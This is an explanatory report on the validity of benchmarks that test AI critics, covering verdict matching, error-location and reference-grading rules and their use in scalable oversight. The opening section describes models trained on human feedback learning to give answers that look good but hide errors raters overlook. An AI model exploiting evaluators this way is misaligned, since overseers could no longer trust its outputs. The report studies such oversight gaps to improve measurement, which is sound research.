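# Do Critique Benchmarks Measure Critique Quality? Validity Problems in Tests of AI Critics

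## What critique benchmarks are for and what it means for a test to be valid

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model, called the critic, finds and explains flaws in an answer written by another model or a person. The critic reads a question and an answer, then writes a critique that says what is wrong, where and why, or that nothing is wrong. Usually it also gives a verdict, its final judgement of whether the answer is correct. Many benchmarks score only the verdict. They compare it with a label that the benchmark's makers attached to the answer, and use verdict accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, as a measure of the critic's skill at critique.

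Whether verdict accuracy is a valid measure of critique quality depends partly on what people want critics for. Psychologists developed this concept of validity for mental tests in the 1950s.

### Why people want AI critics

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If they regularly overlook some kind of error, the model may learn to give answers that look good but contain that error. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes this risk.

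The wider problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. Critics are one proposed solution. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) spells out the underlying assumption that the help must be easier to evaluate than the original work. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Two of the paper's toy tasks illustrate this simply. In one, a model adds two six-digit numbers and the critic names a wrong digit in the sum. In the other, a model assigns true or false to a set of variables to satisfy a list of logical clauses, and the critic names a clause that is false. Whoever checks the critique can look at only that digit or clause.

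In 2022 this was preparation for a problem still to come. OpenAI conceded that its main test task, judging short summaries, took a person only about ten minutes. Two years later McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied a critic called CriticGPT to code from ChatGPT's training data, where contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes on a typical review. Since then sheer volume has added to the difficulty. OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of the respondents, 45% named review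 capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In 47% of cases the respondent's organisation relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves a small discount.)

Evidence so far is mixed on whether critics make people better judges. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws with a critic's help, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage for the simple aids they tried.

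### What a person needs from a critique

McAleese and colleagues ask which of two critiques of the same buggy program is better, one that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, or one that raises two minor but accurate quibbles. They had contractors rate several features of each critique on a seven-point scale instead of relying on a single number. The contractors rated whether the critique covered all the clear and severe problems, whether it caught a particular bug known in advance, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Longer critiques tended to do better on coverage but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks.

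Trębacz and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. The value of showing a reviewer one comment is

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where the first term is the chance that the comment is right times the cost it then saves, the second is the effort of checking it, and the third is the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does.

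Most of what a person needs from a critique follows from this. The flaw should be real, which raises the first probability. It should also be serious, because catching a trivial flaw does little good. The critique should say where the flaw is and give a reason the reader can check, since both make it easier to verify. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage of the answer for this or a similar purpose. When nothing is wrong, the critic should stay silent, because a comment on a sound answer can only waste the reader's time.

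Suppose, for illustration, that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment then saves time on average only if its chance of being right exceeds 37.5%. If the critic quotes the faulty line and supplies an input on which the program fails, checking might take 2 minutes, which lowers the threshold to 27.5%. A bare "incorrect" saves little time because the reviewer still has to search the whole program, which is the work the critic was meant to shorten.

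The formula leaves out the bugs that a critic misses. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower share of bugs caught in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. They recommend the opposite trade-off for automatic checks during a model's training, where they consider an over-sensitive critic acceptable. What a critique should include also depends on who will use it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds constructiveness to accuracy and completeness, meaning that the critique should explain how to fix the fault. In that study, trained people criticised video captions and a model then revised them. All three qualities affected how well models trained on the critiques performed. A person who only has to accept or reject an answer can often do without the fix.

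Writing a critique is a different task from giving a verdict. Saunders and colleagues distinguished three tasks: deciding whether an answer contains a flaw, writing a critique of the answer, and deciding whether a given critique identifies a legitimate shortcoming. Their models were better at detecting flaws than at writing critiques, and they found no clear sign that the gap closed as models grew. This was evidence, as early as 2022, that a model can detect that something is wrong without explaining what.

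### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability or trait that people take it to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years considering what evidence a test needs before publication. They used "construct" to mean an attribute that nobody observes directly but that is assumed to show up in test performance, such as proneness to anxiety.

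Their example is a Test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That coefficient is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. Choosing between these interpretations takes further evidence, for instance that X also correlates with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and has almost no relation to career aims. They conclude that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Similarly, careful counting is enough to show that a critic matched the labels on 85% of the items, but the claim that it is good at critique needs further support.

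Another of their cases closely resembles verdict accuracy. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by asking a judge to observe someone briefly and then predict how that person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so a high score was no evidence that the judge had read the particular person well. Similarly, a critic that calls nearly everything incorrect would score well on a test where most answers are flawed, but that score would be no evidence that it had judged the particular answers well.

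Cronbach and Meehl distinguished several kinds of evidence, and Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added the pair in their title. Four kinds matter most for critics:

- Content validity means that the test items fairly sample the whole range of cases that the tester cares about. A benchmark made up of arithmetic slips gives little evidence about a critic's ability to notice a missing case in a proof.
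- Convergent validity means that independent measures of the same ability agree. Critics that score well should also do well when experts grade their written critiques without knowing who wrote them.
- Discriminant validity means that the score does not follow measures of other abilities too closely. If a benchmark ranks critics just as a test of solving the same problems would, it may simply be a second test of problem-solving.
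- Predictive validity means that the score forecasts performance in the setting one cares about. Higher-scoring critics should give people a larger gain in accuracy at judging answers, a gain known as human uplift.

(Other writers cut the field differently. *Position* (2025), on generative AI, lists seven kinds.)

People easily forget discriminant validity, which Campbell and Fiske illustrated with the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. This test had subtests in several formats, as did a companion test of mental alertness. Three of the social subtests correlated with each other at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, but they correlated with the alertness subtests in the same formats at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The social test therefore did not appear to measure a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test is a mixture of a trait and a method, and that two tests can agree because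 they share the method. Two critique benchmarks that both ask for a yes-or-no verdict on mathematics problems could agree for that reason alone.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the standard psychological method for extracting abilities from scores mostly recovered model size. Bigger models do better on nearly everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly across a mixed group of models even if they have little else in common. This makes convergent evidence easy to find and discriminant evidence hard to find.

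A critique benchmark's correlation with problem-solving is hard to interpret until someone has said how much overlap to expect. Cronbach and Meehl give an example where the expected overlap is zero. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. A critique benchmark that correlated 0.80 with problem-solving would likewise share 64% of its variation with it. But some of that overlap is to be expected, because critique is not independent of problem-solving by any sensible definition. Someone with no grasp of a subject will rarely spot a subtle error in it.

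Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should set out how an ability should relate to simpler tasks and to neighbouring abilities before building a benchmark for it. This is Cronbach and Meehl's approach, and Freiesleben prefers it to two later ones. Denny Borsboom's approach requires that the construct exist and cause the scores, which is hard to establish for "reasoning" in a language model. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on the evidence for a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that their approach explains too little about what the construct is.

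The objection is weaker for critics than for reasoning in general, because we know what critics are for, which is to help people oversee AI systems. We could therefore measure human uplift directly, without the theory, but uplift is hardest to measure when people cannot reliably check the answers, which is when critics matter most. An experimenter has to know the right answers to tell whether people judged better. Cronbach and Meehl reserved construct validation for situations like this, where no available criterion is fully adequate.

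### How well benchmarks support their claims

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how much attention the makers of language-model benchmarks pay to such questions. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claims drawn from the results.

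| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Scores by exact match alone | 40.7% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of its own validity | 53.4% |

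Only 23 entries in the review's detailed tally, about 5%, compared benchmark results with results from realistic use, as one would by comparing a model's medical exam scores with how well it supports doctors in practice. This is the closest the review comes to counting tests of predictive validity. The headline figure for comparison with a more realistic setting is higher, at 31.2% of articles, because it includes 119 entries that qualified because the reviewers considered the benchmark realistic in itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a different review of 84 papers with a similar result, in which 83% covered technical performance and only 30% covered any human-centred evaluation.

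The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is moderate. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It covers language-model benchmarks in general, not critique benchmarks specifically, so it is better evidence about common practice in the field than about any one test.

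Two of the review's eight recommendations apply to critics almost word for word. The first is to define the phenomenon precisely and measure any parts separately. Critique includes noticing that something is wrong, locating it, explaining why it is wrong, and judging how much it matters. The second is to measure only the phenomenon, which requires checking for confounders, meaning other abilities that could raise or lower the score. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the suspected confounder on its own. For a critique benchmark, that would mean giving each model the underlying problems to solve and measuring how much its success on them explains its verdicts. They also recommend checking whether a model's failures correlate with the confounder, which can reveal the problem even when the average score is high.

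### From test item to claim about oversight

The scheme of phenomenon, task, metric and claim suits benchmarks in general. Critique benchmarks call for a finer division, because the thing to score is a text about another text, and somebody has to decide what the right criticism would have been. The steps run in this order:

item → answer key → critic's output → scoring rule → score → claim about oversight

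Suppose a test item asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and the answer crosses out the 6 in the numerator and denominator to get 1/4. This reaches the right result by an invalid method. A mistake in the reasoning is called a process error, whether or not it makes the final answer wrong.

The answer key is whatever the benchmark treats as the truth about the item. If the benchmark's makers looked only at the final result, the key here is "correct".

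Two critics respond. One explains why striking out digits is not a legitimate step and gives the verdict "incorrect". The other divides 16 and 64 by 16, gets 1/4, and gives the verdict "correct" because the results agree, without checking the working. Under a scoring rule that compares verdicts with the key, only the second critic earns the point.

The score averages many such comparisons. A few items like this one would hardly change it, but many could put the two critics in the wrong order. Someone then reads the score and claims that the second critic would be more helpful to a person supervising an AI system, although on this item, at least, that person would have learned something only from the first.

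In this case the problem began with the answer key, but a validity problem can enter at any link in the chain. The items may cover the wrong kinds of mistake, or they may have appeared in the critic's training data. The scoring rule may discard the part of the output that a person would use. A score can also become a worse measure of the underlying ability as developers tune their models to the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) traces this pattern through both benchmarks and the reward signals used in training. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when a test's prediction fails, "any link in the chain may be wrong", and the failure alone does not show which.

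The last link can break even when the others hold. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they were more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Similarly, a benchmark could accurately measure how well critics find mistakes in school mathematics, and a law firm could still be making a mistake if it bought the top scorer to check its contracts.

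## How benchmarks turn a written critique into a score

Benchmarks have to reduce a written critique to a number, and most use one of three scoring rules or a variant of one. In verdict matching, a program compares the critic's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" with the label. In location matching, it compares the step the critic names as the first mistake with the step people marked. In reference comparison, a second language model reads the critique alongside a reference critique prepared in advance and grades it.

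The best-known examples of these rules date from 2023 and 2024. Their rankings are outdated because newer models have overtaken those tested, such as PaLM-2, GPT-4 and o1-mini, but the rules are still in use.

### Twelve pens and four critiques

Suppose pens cost 2 dollars for 3, and the question is what 12 pens cost after 25% off. A model answers in four steps, numbered from 0:

- Step 0: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs.
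- Step 1: 4 × 2 = 8 dollars.
- Step 2: 25% of 8 dollars is a discount of 2 dollars.
- Step 3: 8 + 2 = 10, so the pens cost 10 dollars.

The right answer is 6 dollars, and the only mistake is the addition in step 3. Four critics read the solution, and all four give the verdict "incorrect":

- Wrong addition: "Step 3 adds the discount. It should subtract it, which gives 6 dollars."
- Pack count: "Step 0 is wrong, because 12 pens make 3 packs."
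- Wrong reason: "Step 3 is wrong, because the discount should be added once for each pack, which gives 16 dollars."
- Recalculation: "I get 6."

Only the wrong-addition critique gives a reader what they need. The pack-count critique flags a step that is correct. The wrong-reason critique identifies the faulty step but proposes a fix that makes the answer worse. The recalculation gives the right total, but the reader still has to find the mistake.

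### Matching the verdict

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of two benchmarks called CriticBench. Each of its 3,234 items pairs a question with an answer from PaLM-2, then Google's main language model. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of Python programming problems, and a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Exactly half of the answers are correct.

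The critic sees a few worked examples, writes an analysis of the answer, and ends with a line that gives its judgment as "correct" or "incorrect". A program searches the output for that line and ignores everything before it. The score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{verdicts that match the label}}{\text{all items}}$$

averaged over eight runs. If the program finds no judgment, it records "correct". A critic that wrote excellent analyses and always forgot the closing line would therefore score 50%.

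The paper illustrates the task with an answer that gets the price of razors wrong because it overlooks a buy-one-get-one-free offer. The critic points out the oversight, works out the right price and concludes that the answer is incorrect, but it would have earned the same point for the word "incorrect" alone.

Luo and colleagues say that they disregard the analysis. They argue that the verdict can stand in for it because earlier work found that when models reason step by step, sound reasoning and correct final answers tend to go together. But the work they cite is about models solving problems, where a blind guess is almost never right. A verdict has only two possible values, so a critic whose analysis is worthless still has an even chance of being right on this benchmark. The best PaLM-2 model scored 54.14% on the programming items, barely above chance.

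Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, used the same name for a broader test, with 3,825 items from 15 datasets. It covers mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code, and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. The critic again ends with a fixed verdict, here "correct" or "wrong". (In a further stage the model rewrites the answer, and the rewritten answer gets its own score.) Instead of accuracy, Lin and colleagues use an F1 score, which combines two quantities:

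$$P = \frac{\text{wrong answers flagged}}{\text{all answers flagged}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{wrong answers flagged}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision (P) falls when the critic flags sound answers, and recall (R) falls when it misses flawed ones. Lin and colleagues chose F1 partly to guard against imbalance between the two classes. F1 penalizes a critic that approves everything, which has a recall of zero and scores zero, but it rewards one that rejects everything. Because 51.63% of the answers are wrong, that critic has a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 68.1. Of the 15 general-purpose models they tested with worked examples, only GPT-4 beat that, with 86.04. The runner-up, Mixtral-8×7b, scored 63.98.

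The benchmark can also give a critique score to a model that has written no critique. Lin and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for an analysis and another that asked only for the verdict. Seven of the ten models they tested both ways scored lower when they had to write the analysis, with GPT-3.5 dropping from 69.94 to 51.44. One possible reason is that writing an analysis made some models more lenient, which this scoring rule penalizes heavily. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, flagged 22.04% of answers under the verdict-only prompt but 4.8% when it wrote an analysis.

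Lin and colleagues defend the two-way verdict in their discussion of limitations. They argue that finer criteria suit particular tasks and don't generalise, that human grading is expensive, and that GPT-4 is a biased grader that could not fairly grade itself. These are good reasons to use the two-way verdict, but they don't show that it measures the quality of a critique. Their remaining argument, which does bear on validity, is that judging whether the reasoning or its result contains an error matters most in reasoning tasks. That judgement may be enough for someone who only has to accept or reject an answer, but not for a reviewer who has to find the fault.

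Other researchers have since built on this test without making the same choice of what to score. *RealCritic* (2025) reused the test's code and prompts to generate critiques with separate fields for the analysis and the verdict. Graduate students then checked the arguments in the analysis.

### Matching the location of the error

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, require the critic to locate an error as well as detect it. Each of the benchmark's 3,400 items is a mathematics problem with a solution in numbered steps. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any. The critic checks the solution step by step and returns the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. In the pens example, the label would be 3.

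Some benchmarks test whether a critic can find the earliest mistake in a solution, because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution gives x = 2 when x should be 3, the later steps may all follow correctly from that false value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call them wrong.

The program computes two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic returned exactly the marked step, and the other is the share of sound solutions for which it returned −1. The final score is their harmonic mean, also called F1, though it is a different quantity from the F1 in Lin and colleagues' benchmark:

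$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times A_{\text{flawed}} \times A_{\text{sound}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{sound}}}$$

A critic that approves every solution always returns −1. It is right about every sound solution, so $A_{\text{sound}}$ is 100%. A flawed solution is never labelled −1, so $A_{\text{flawed}}$ is 0%. This makes the numerator zero, so the score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. A critic that always blames step 0 also scores zero, because it never approves a sound solution.

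Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct came close to the first case on the subset with the hardest problems. It approved 98.3% of sound solutions and located the error in 0.9% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 1.8.

The harmonic mean can still hide large differences between critics that are not lazy. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, GPT-4o scored 51.4 and a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained to check steps scored 50.7. But GPT-4o failed to approve 41.6% of the sound solutions, compared with 12.7% for the small model. That difference would matter to someone who has to follow up every complaint.

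$A_{\text{flawed}}$ can also understate how often a critic catches bad solutions, because a critic that flags a bad solution but names the wrong step gets the same zero as one that approved it. The pack-count critique would score zero, although its author noticed that the answer was wrong. But requiring the right step reduces the role of luck. A critic that picks one of the four pen steps at random has a one-in-four chance of being right, and guessing is harder on the hardest problems, where flawed solutions average 8.6 steps.

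The right location depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redo the paragraph breaks, because some solutions were split into tiny fragments and others into long blocks. If steps 2 and 3 of the pen solution were a single paragraph, a critic that wrongly objected to the size of the discount would get full marks.

The explanation does not affect the score. Zheng and colleagues print a long critique in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, examines a solution that uses a false cosine identity. The model tests the identity at 30 degrees, finds that it fails, and states the correct version. A reader would find this useful, but the program compares only the final "2".

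For the open models, Zheng and colleagues got that number by sampling eight critiques per item and taking a majority vote on the step. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 this way, ahead of GPT-4o's 61.9, which came from a single critique per item. A person who asks for a critique normally reads only one, and when QwQ-32B-Preview wrote only one per item, its average over the four subsets was 49.1. That run always took the most likely next word, which may handicap a reasoning model, so the true benefit of voting could be smaller than this difference.

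ProcessBench also tests process reward models, which are trained to rate each step of a solution, usually so that developers can use the ratings to train or steer another model. Many of these models output only a number per step, with no written critique, so researchers treat the first step rated as wrong as the model's answer. ProcessBench scores these answers on the same scale as written critiques. This makes it easy to compare error detectors, but it also means that the score can't reflect how well a critique explains an error.

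Much recent use of the benchmark is of this kind. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows the benchmark's protocol to compare process reward models, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the benchmark alongside a second step-level test. *GPRM* (2026), another paper on such models, cites it in November 2026.

Some of the models give graded scores, so researchers must pick a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the threshold that gives the best F1 on one of ProcessBench's own subsets, as Zheng and colleagues did with a different subset. This tunes the threshold on part of the test, but the effect seems small. When Zheng and colleagues gave two models the best threshold for each subset separately, no score rose by more than 4.2 points.

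Other papers have applied the same idea in different settings. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) has one model solve a problem and criticise its own steps as it goes. It uses a harmonic mean of the same form because correct cases often outnumber incorrect ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) applies step-level checking to open-ended problems in frontier mathematics. One reason to use harder problems is that o1-mini had already scored 93.2 on ProcessBench's school-level problems in 2024 and averaged 87.9 overall.

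### Comparing with a reference critique

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores the text of the critique itself. The benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation, summarising, general chat, mathematics and code. Each answer has a reference critique, which GPT-4 drafted and people then checked and revised.

To score a new critique, GPT-4 receives the question, the answer, the reference critique and the new critique. The prompt tells it that the reference is worth 8 out of 10 and that a better critique may score higher. GPT-4 first writes out a comparison and then gives a grade from 1 to 10. The critic's score is the average:

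$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{grade}(\text{critique}_i, \text{reference}_i)$$

The reference critique can change a grade substantially. In one case, a user asked for a recipe for Koldskål, a sweet Danish dish, and received an endlessly repeating list of vegetables. The critique being graded was a single sentence pointing out that the recipe was missing. When GPT-4 graded it with the reference, it gave it a 2, because the reference also covered the wrong ingredients, the repetition and the lack of instructions. Without the reference, GPT-4 gave it an 8 and praised it for being succinct. A reader who wants only the main problem might agree with the 8. The lower grade depends on the assumption that a good critique covers everything in the reference.

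Over many cases, though, the reference brings GPT-4's grades of critiques closer to people's. Lan and colleagues measured this agreement with a rank correlation on which 100 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 66.18 with references and 47.26 without, while an average human grader scored 79.03. They also found no sign that longer critiques got higher grades, a common bias in language models used as judges.

They then checked whether better-graded critiques led to better revisions. When Llama2-70B-Chat revised answers to the open-ended tasks, critiques with average grades of 5.63, 6.85 and 8.00 led to revisions graded 5.54, 6.32 and 7.11. This is encouraging but a little circular, because GPT-4 graded both the critiques and the revisions. In mathematics and code, where the revised answer is either right or wrong, better critiques again led to better revisions, and the gap was much wider. But GPT-4 had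 the correct answers when it drafted the best critiques for those tasks, which may have made them unusually good hints.

CriticEval also asks critics to rate each answer with a number, and measures how well these ratings correlate with human ones. A rating is a verdict on a scale, so the benchmark allows a rough check on whether models that judge answers well also write good critiques. They often do, but Claude-instant-1 scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo on critiques (5.88 against 5.21) and lower on agreement with human ratings (42.78 against 51.44).

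*MM-CRITIC* (2025) applies this approach to critics that handle images as well as text. It reports both verdict accuracy and a judge's grade, with the reference again fixed at a score of 8.

A newer variant replaces the single grade with a count of matching points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) has a language model count how many points in a critique also appear in critiques by people. *EnGRICH* (2026), which tests critiques that compare two answers, uses GPT-5.5 to turn human feedback into a checklist of three to seven items and pairs each item with at most one claim in the critique. Both arrive at the same formula:

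$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

where M is the amount of matching, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points in the reference. With three points in the reference, a critique that makes one claim and gets it right scores 0.5. So does a critique that makes five claims of which two match.

Matching points is easier to audit than a grade out of 10, but the result depends on how someone divides the reference into points. In the pen example, suppose the checklist has two points: step 3 should subtract the discount, and the total should be 6 dollars. The wrong-addition critique makes both points and scores 1. The bare "I get 6" makes one and scores 0.67, although it doesn't locate or explain the error. If the checklist left out the correct total, "I get 6" would score 0.

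### The four critiques under the three rules

The grades in the last column are estimates based on how GPT-4 graded similar critiques in Lan and colleagues' published cases. GPT-4 gave a 2 to a critique that missed the factual errors in an answer about 1920s music, and a 4 to one that preferred the right translation but misjudged a key word.

| Critique (all say "incorrect") | Verdict matching | Location matching | Reference comparison (out of 10) |
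|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong addition: step 3 should subtract | 1 | 1 | about 8 |
| Pack count: step 0 should give 3 packs | 1 | 0 | about 2 |
| Wrong reason: step 3 should add more | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Recalculation: "I get 6" | 1 | 0 | 2 to 4 |

Verdict matching treats the four critiques as equally good. Location matching separates them, but it puts the wrong-reason critique level with the wrong-addition critique, and someone who followed the wrong-reason critique would end up charging 16 dollars for the pens. It also ranks the wrong-reason critique above the recalculation, which at least has the right total. (ProcessBench requires a step number, so in practice the fourth critic would have to supply one, and might guess well.)

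Only reference comparison can distinguish a correct reason from an incorrect one when both are given for the same step, and whether it does depends on the judge. GPT-4 would have to detect that adding the discount four times makes no sense. In a hard proof, the equivalent mistake could be as difficult to detect as the original error.

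## Correct verdicts reached for wrong reasons

The pack-count critique of the pen problem objected to a correct step, but it still got full marks under verdict matching because the solution was wrong elsewhere. Any false objection to a flawed answer leads to the right verdict, because "incorrect" describes the answer correctly whatever the flaw is. When the answer is sound, the critic can reach the right verdict without giving any reason.

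A correct verdict with a false reason can do harm. A reviewer who checks the objection to step 0 will find that the step is correct, and may then conclude that the whole solution is correct.

### A model of guessing

Suppose that a critic settles an item properly with probability $d$. On a flawed answer this means finding the flaw, and on a sound one it means checking the work and finding nothing wrong. The rest of the time the critic guesses, and the guess is right with probability $g$. Its accuracy is then

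$$a = d + (1-d)g$$

and the share of its right verdicts that have no sound reason behind them is

$$u = \frac{(1-d)g}{d + (1-d)g}$$

A critic that settles 40% of items by checking them and flips a coin for the rest has $d = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$. Out of 100 verdicts, it gets 40 right by checking and, on average, another 30 by luck. It scores 70%, but 30 of its 70 correct verdicts (43%) are guesses.

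When guesses are coin flips, lucky right verdicts are as common as wrong ones. That gives a quick estimate of luck from the score alone: about 30 lucky verdicts per 100 for a critic that scores 70%, but only about 5 for one that scores 95%. If guessing always worked like this, verdict accuracy would be a decent measure for strong critics. But guesses can be much better than coin flips:

| Settles properly ($d$) | Guesses right ($g$) | Accuracy | Right verdicts without a sound reason |
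|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 70% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 85% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 85% | 53% |

Two of these critics score 85%, though one settles 70% of the items and the other only 40%.

A critic can reach correct verdicts without finding any flaws. Answers to hard problems are wrong more often, so a critic that rejects every answer to a hard-looking problem will usually do better than chance. A critic can also compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes critics that approved every intermediate step of a solution and then called the last one incorrect because the result didn't match a reference solution the researchers had supplied.

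The model is crude because it treats finding a flaw as all or nothing and assumes that a critic that finds one always gives the right verdict. But even this model has two unknowns, and accuracy alone can't determine both, so somebody has to read the critiques.

### Reading the critiques

*RealCritic* includes an audit of this kind, using 100 problems from the competition-mathematics part of Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the critiques. Graduate students in science and engineering then read each problem, the reference solution, the solution under review and the critique. They judged, yes or no, whether the critique had one particular flaw, and any critique that did counted as low quality.

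When the critic correctly judged a solution wrong, the charge was that its analysis had missed the true error. When it correctly judged a solution right, the charge was that its analysis had still alleged an error in one of the steps. When its verdict was wrong, the charge was only that its analysis contradicted the verdict.

| | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match | All |
|---|---|---|---|
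| High-quality critique | 55.3% (68) | 14.6% (18) | 69.9% (86) |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% (32) | 4.1% (5) | 30.1% (37) |
| All | 81.3% (100) | 18.7% (23) | 100% (123) |

(The counts in brackets are a reconstruction. Percentages with these decimals can't come from 100 critiques, but they fit 123 exactly, so some problems probably supplied more than one.)

The verdict matched in 81.3% of critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques had a matching verdict and were poor, so 32% of those with a matching verdict were poor. Under the guessing model, the critic judged about 55% of the items without guessing and guessed right on 58% of the rest, only a little better than a coin flip.

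*RealCritic* says that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass for high-quality ones, but in its table, 32 of the 37 low-quality critiques (86%) had correct verdicts and would have earned full credit. Judging critiques solely by whether their verdicts were correct agreed with the raters 59% of the time, compared with 70% for calling every critique good.

High-quality critiques were also no more common among matched verdicts (68%) than among unmatched ones (78%), but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. A critique that approves every step of a flawed solution and then calls the solution correct is useless to a reader, but this audit counts it as high quality because it doesn't contradict itself. The 78% therefore measures little more than whether the critic was consistent.

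The sample is also too small for the comparison. With only 23 unmatched verdicts, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 12 points in favour of matched verdicts and 26 points against them. The 32% figure is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 42%. It shows that a substantial minority of this critic's correct verdicts on these problems came with a bad analysis, but it isn't enough to estimate the rate for critics in general. The published protocol also includes no measure of how often two raters would agree. Some of the 32 analyses counted as low quality may have been rated too harshly, because a critic that pointed out a bad step but accepted the solution's correct answer would have been counted among them.

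### Vulnerabilities found in the wrong place

In software security, the explanation matters more than usual because a developer has to write a patch from it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and the other was the patched version. The models explained their verdicts in free text, and two security experts audited every response.

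The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, where random guessing would score 50%. They named the right type of vulnerability in only 3% to 16% of cases. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 60%, but wrongly flagged 49% of the patched functions. Those two figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, yet it named the right type for only 16% of them. In some cases a model may have described the fault well but chosen a related category, though this would have to happen very often to account for the whole gap.

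An example from Hu and colleagues shows how a right verdict can mislead. A function removes an entry from a cache, frees its memory, and then causes a use-after-free bug by writing the entry's name to a log. A model correctly reported a use-after-free but attributed it to an earlier line, because it relied on a stale comment there suggesting that taking the entry out of the index also freed it. A second model, assigned to judge the explanation, made the same mistake. A developer who followed the explanation would patch the earlier line and could easily leave the real bug in place.

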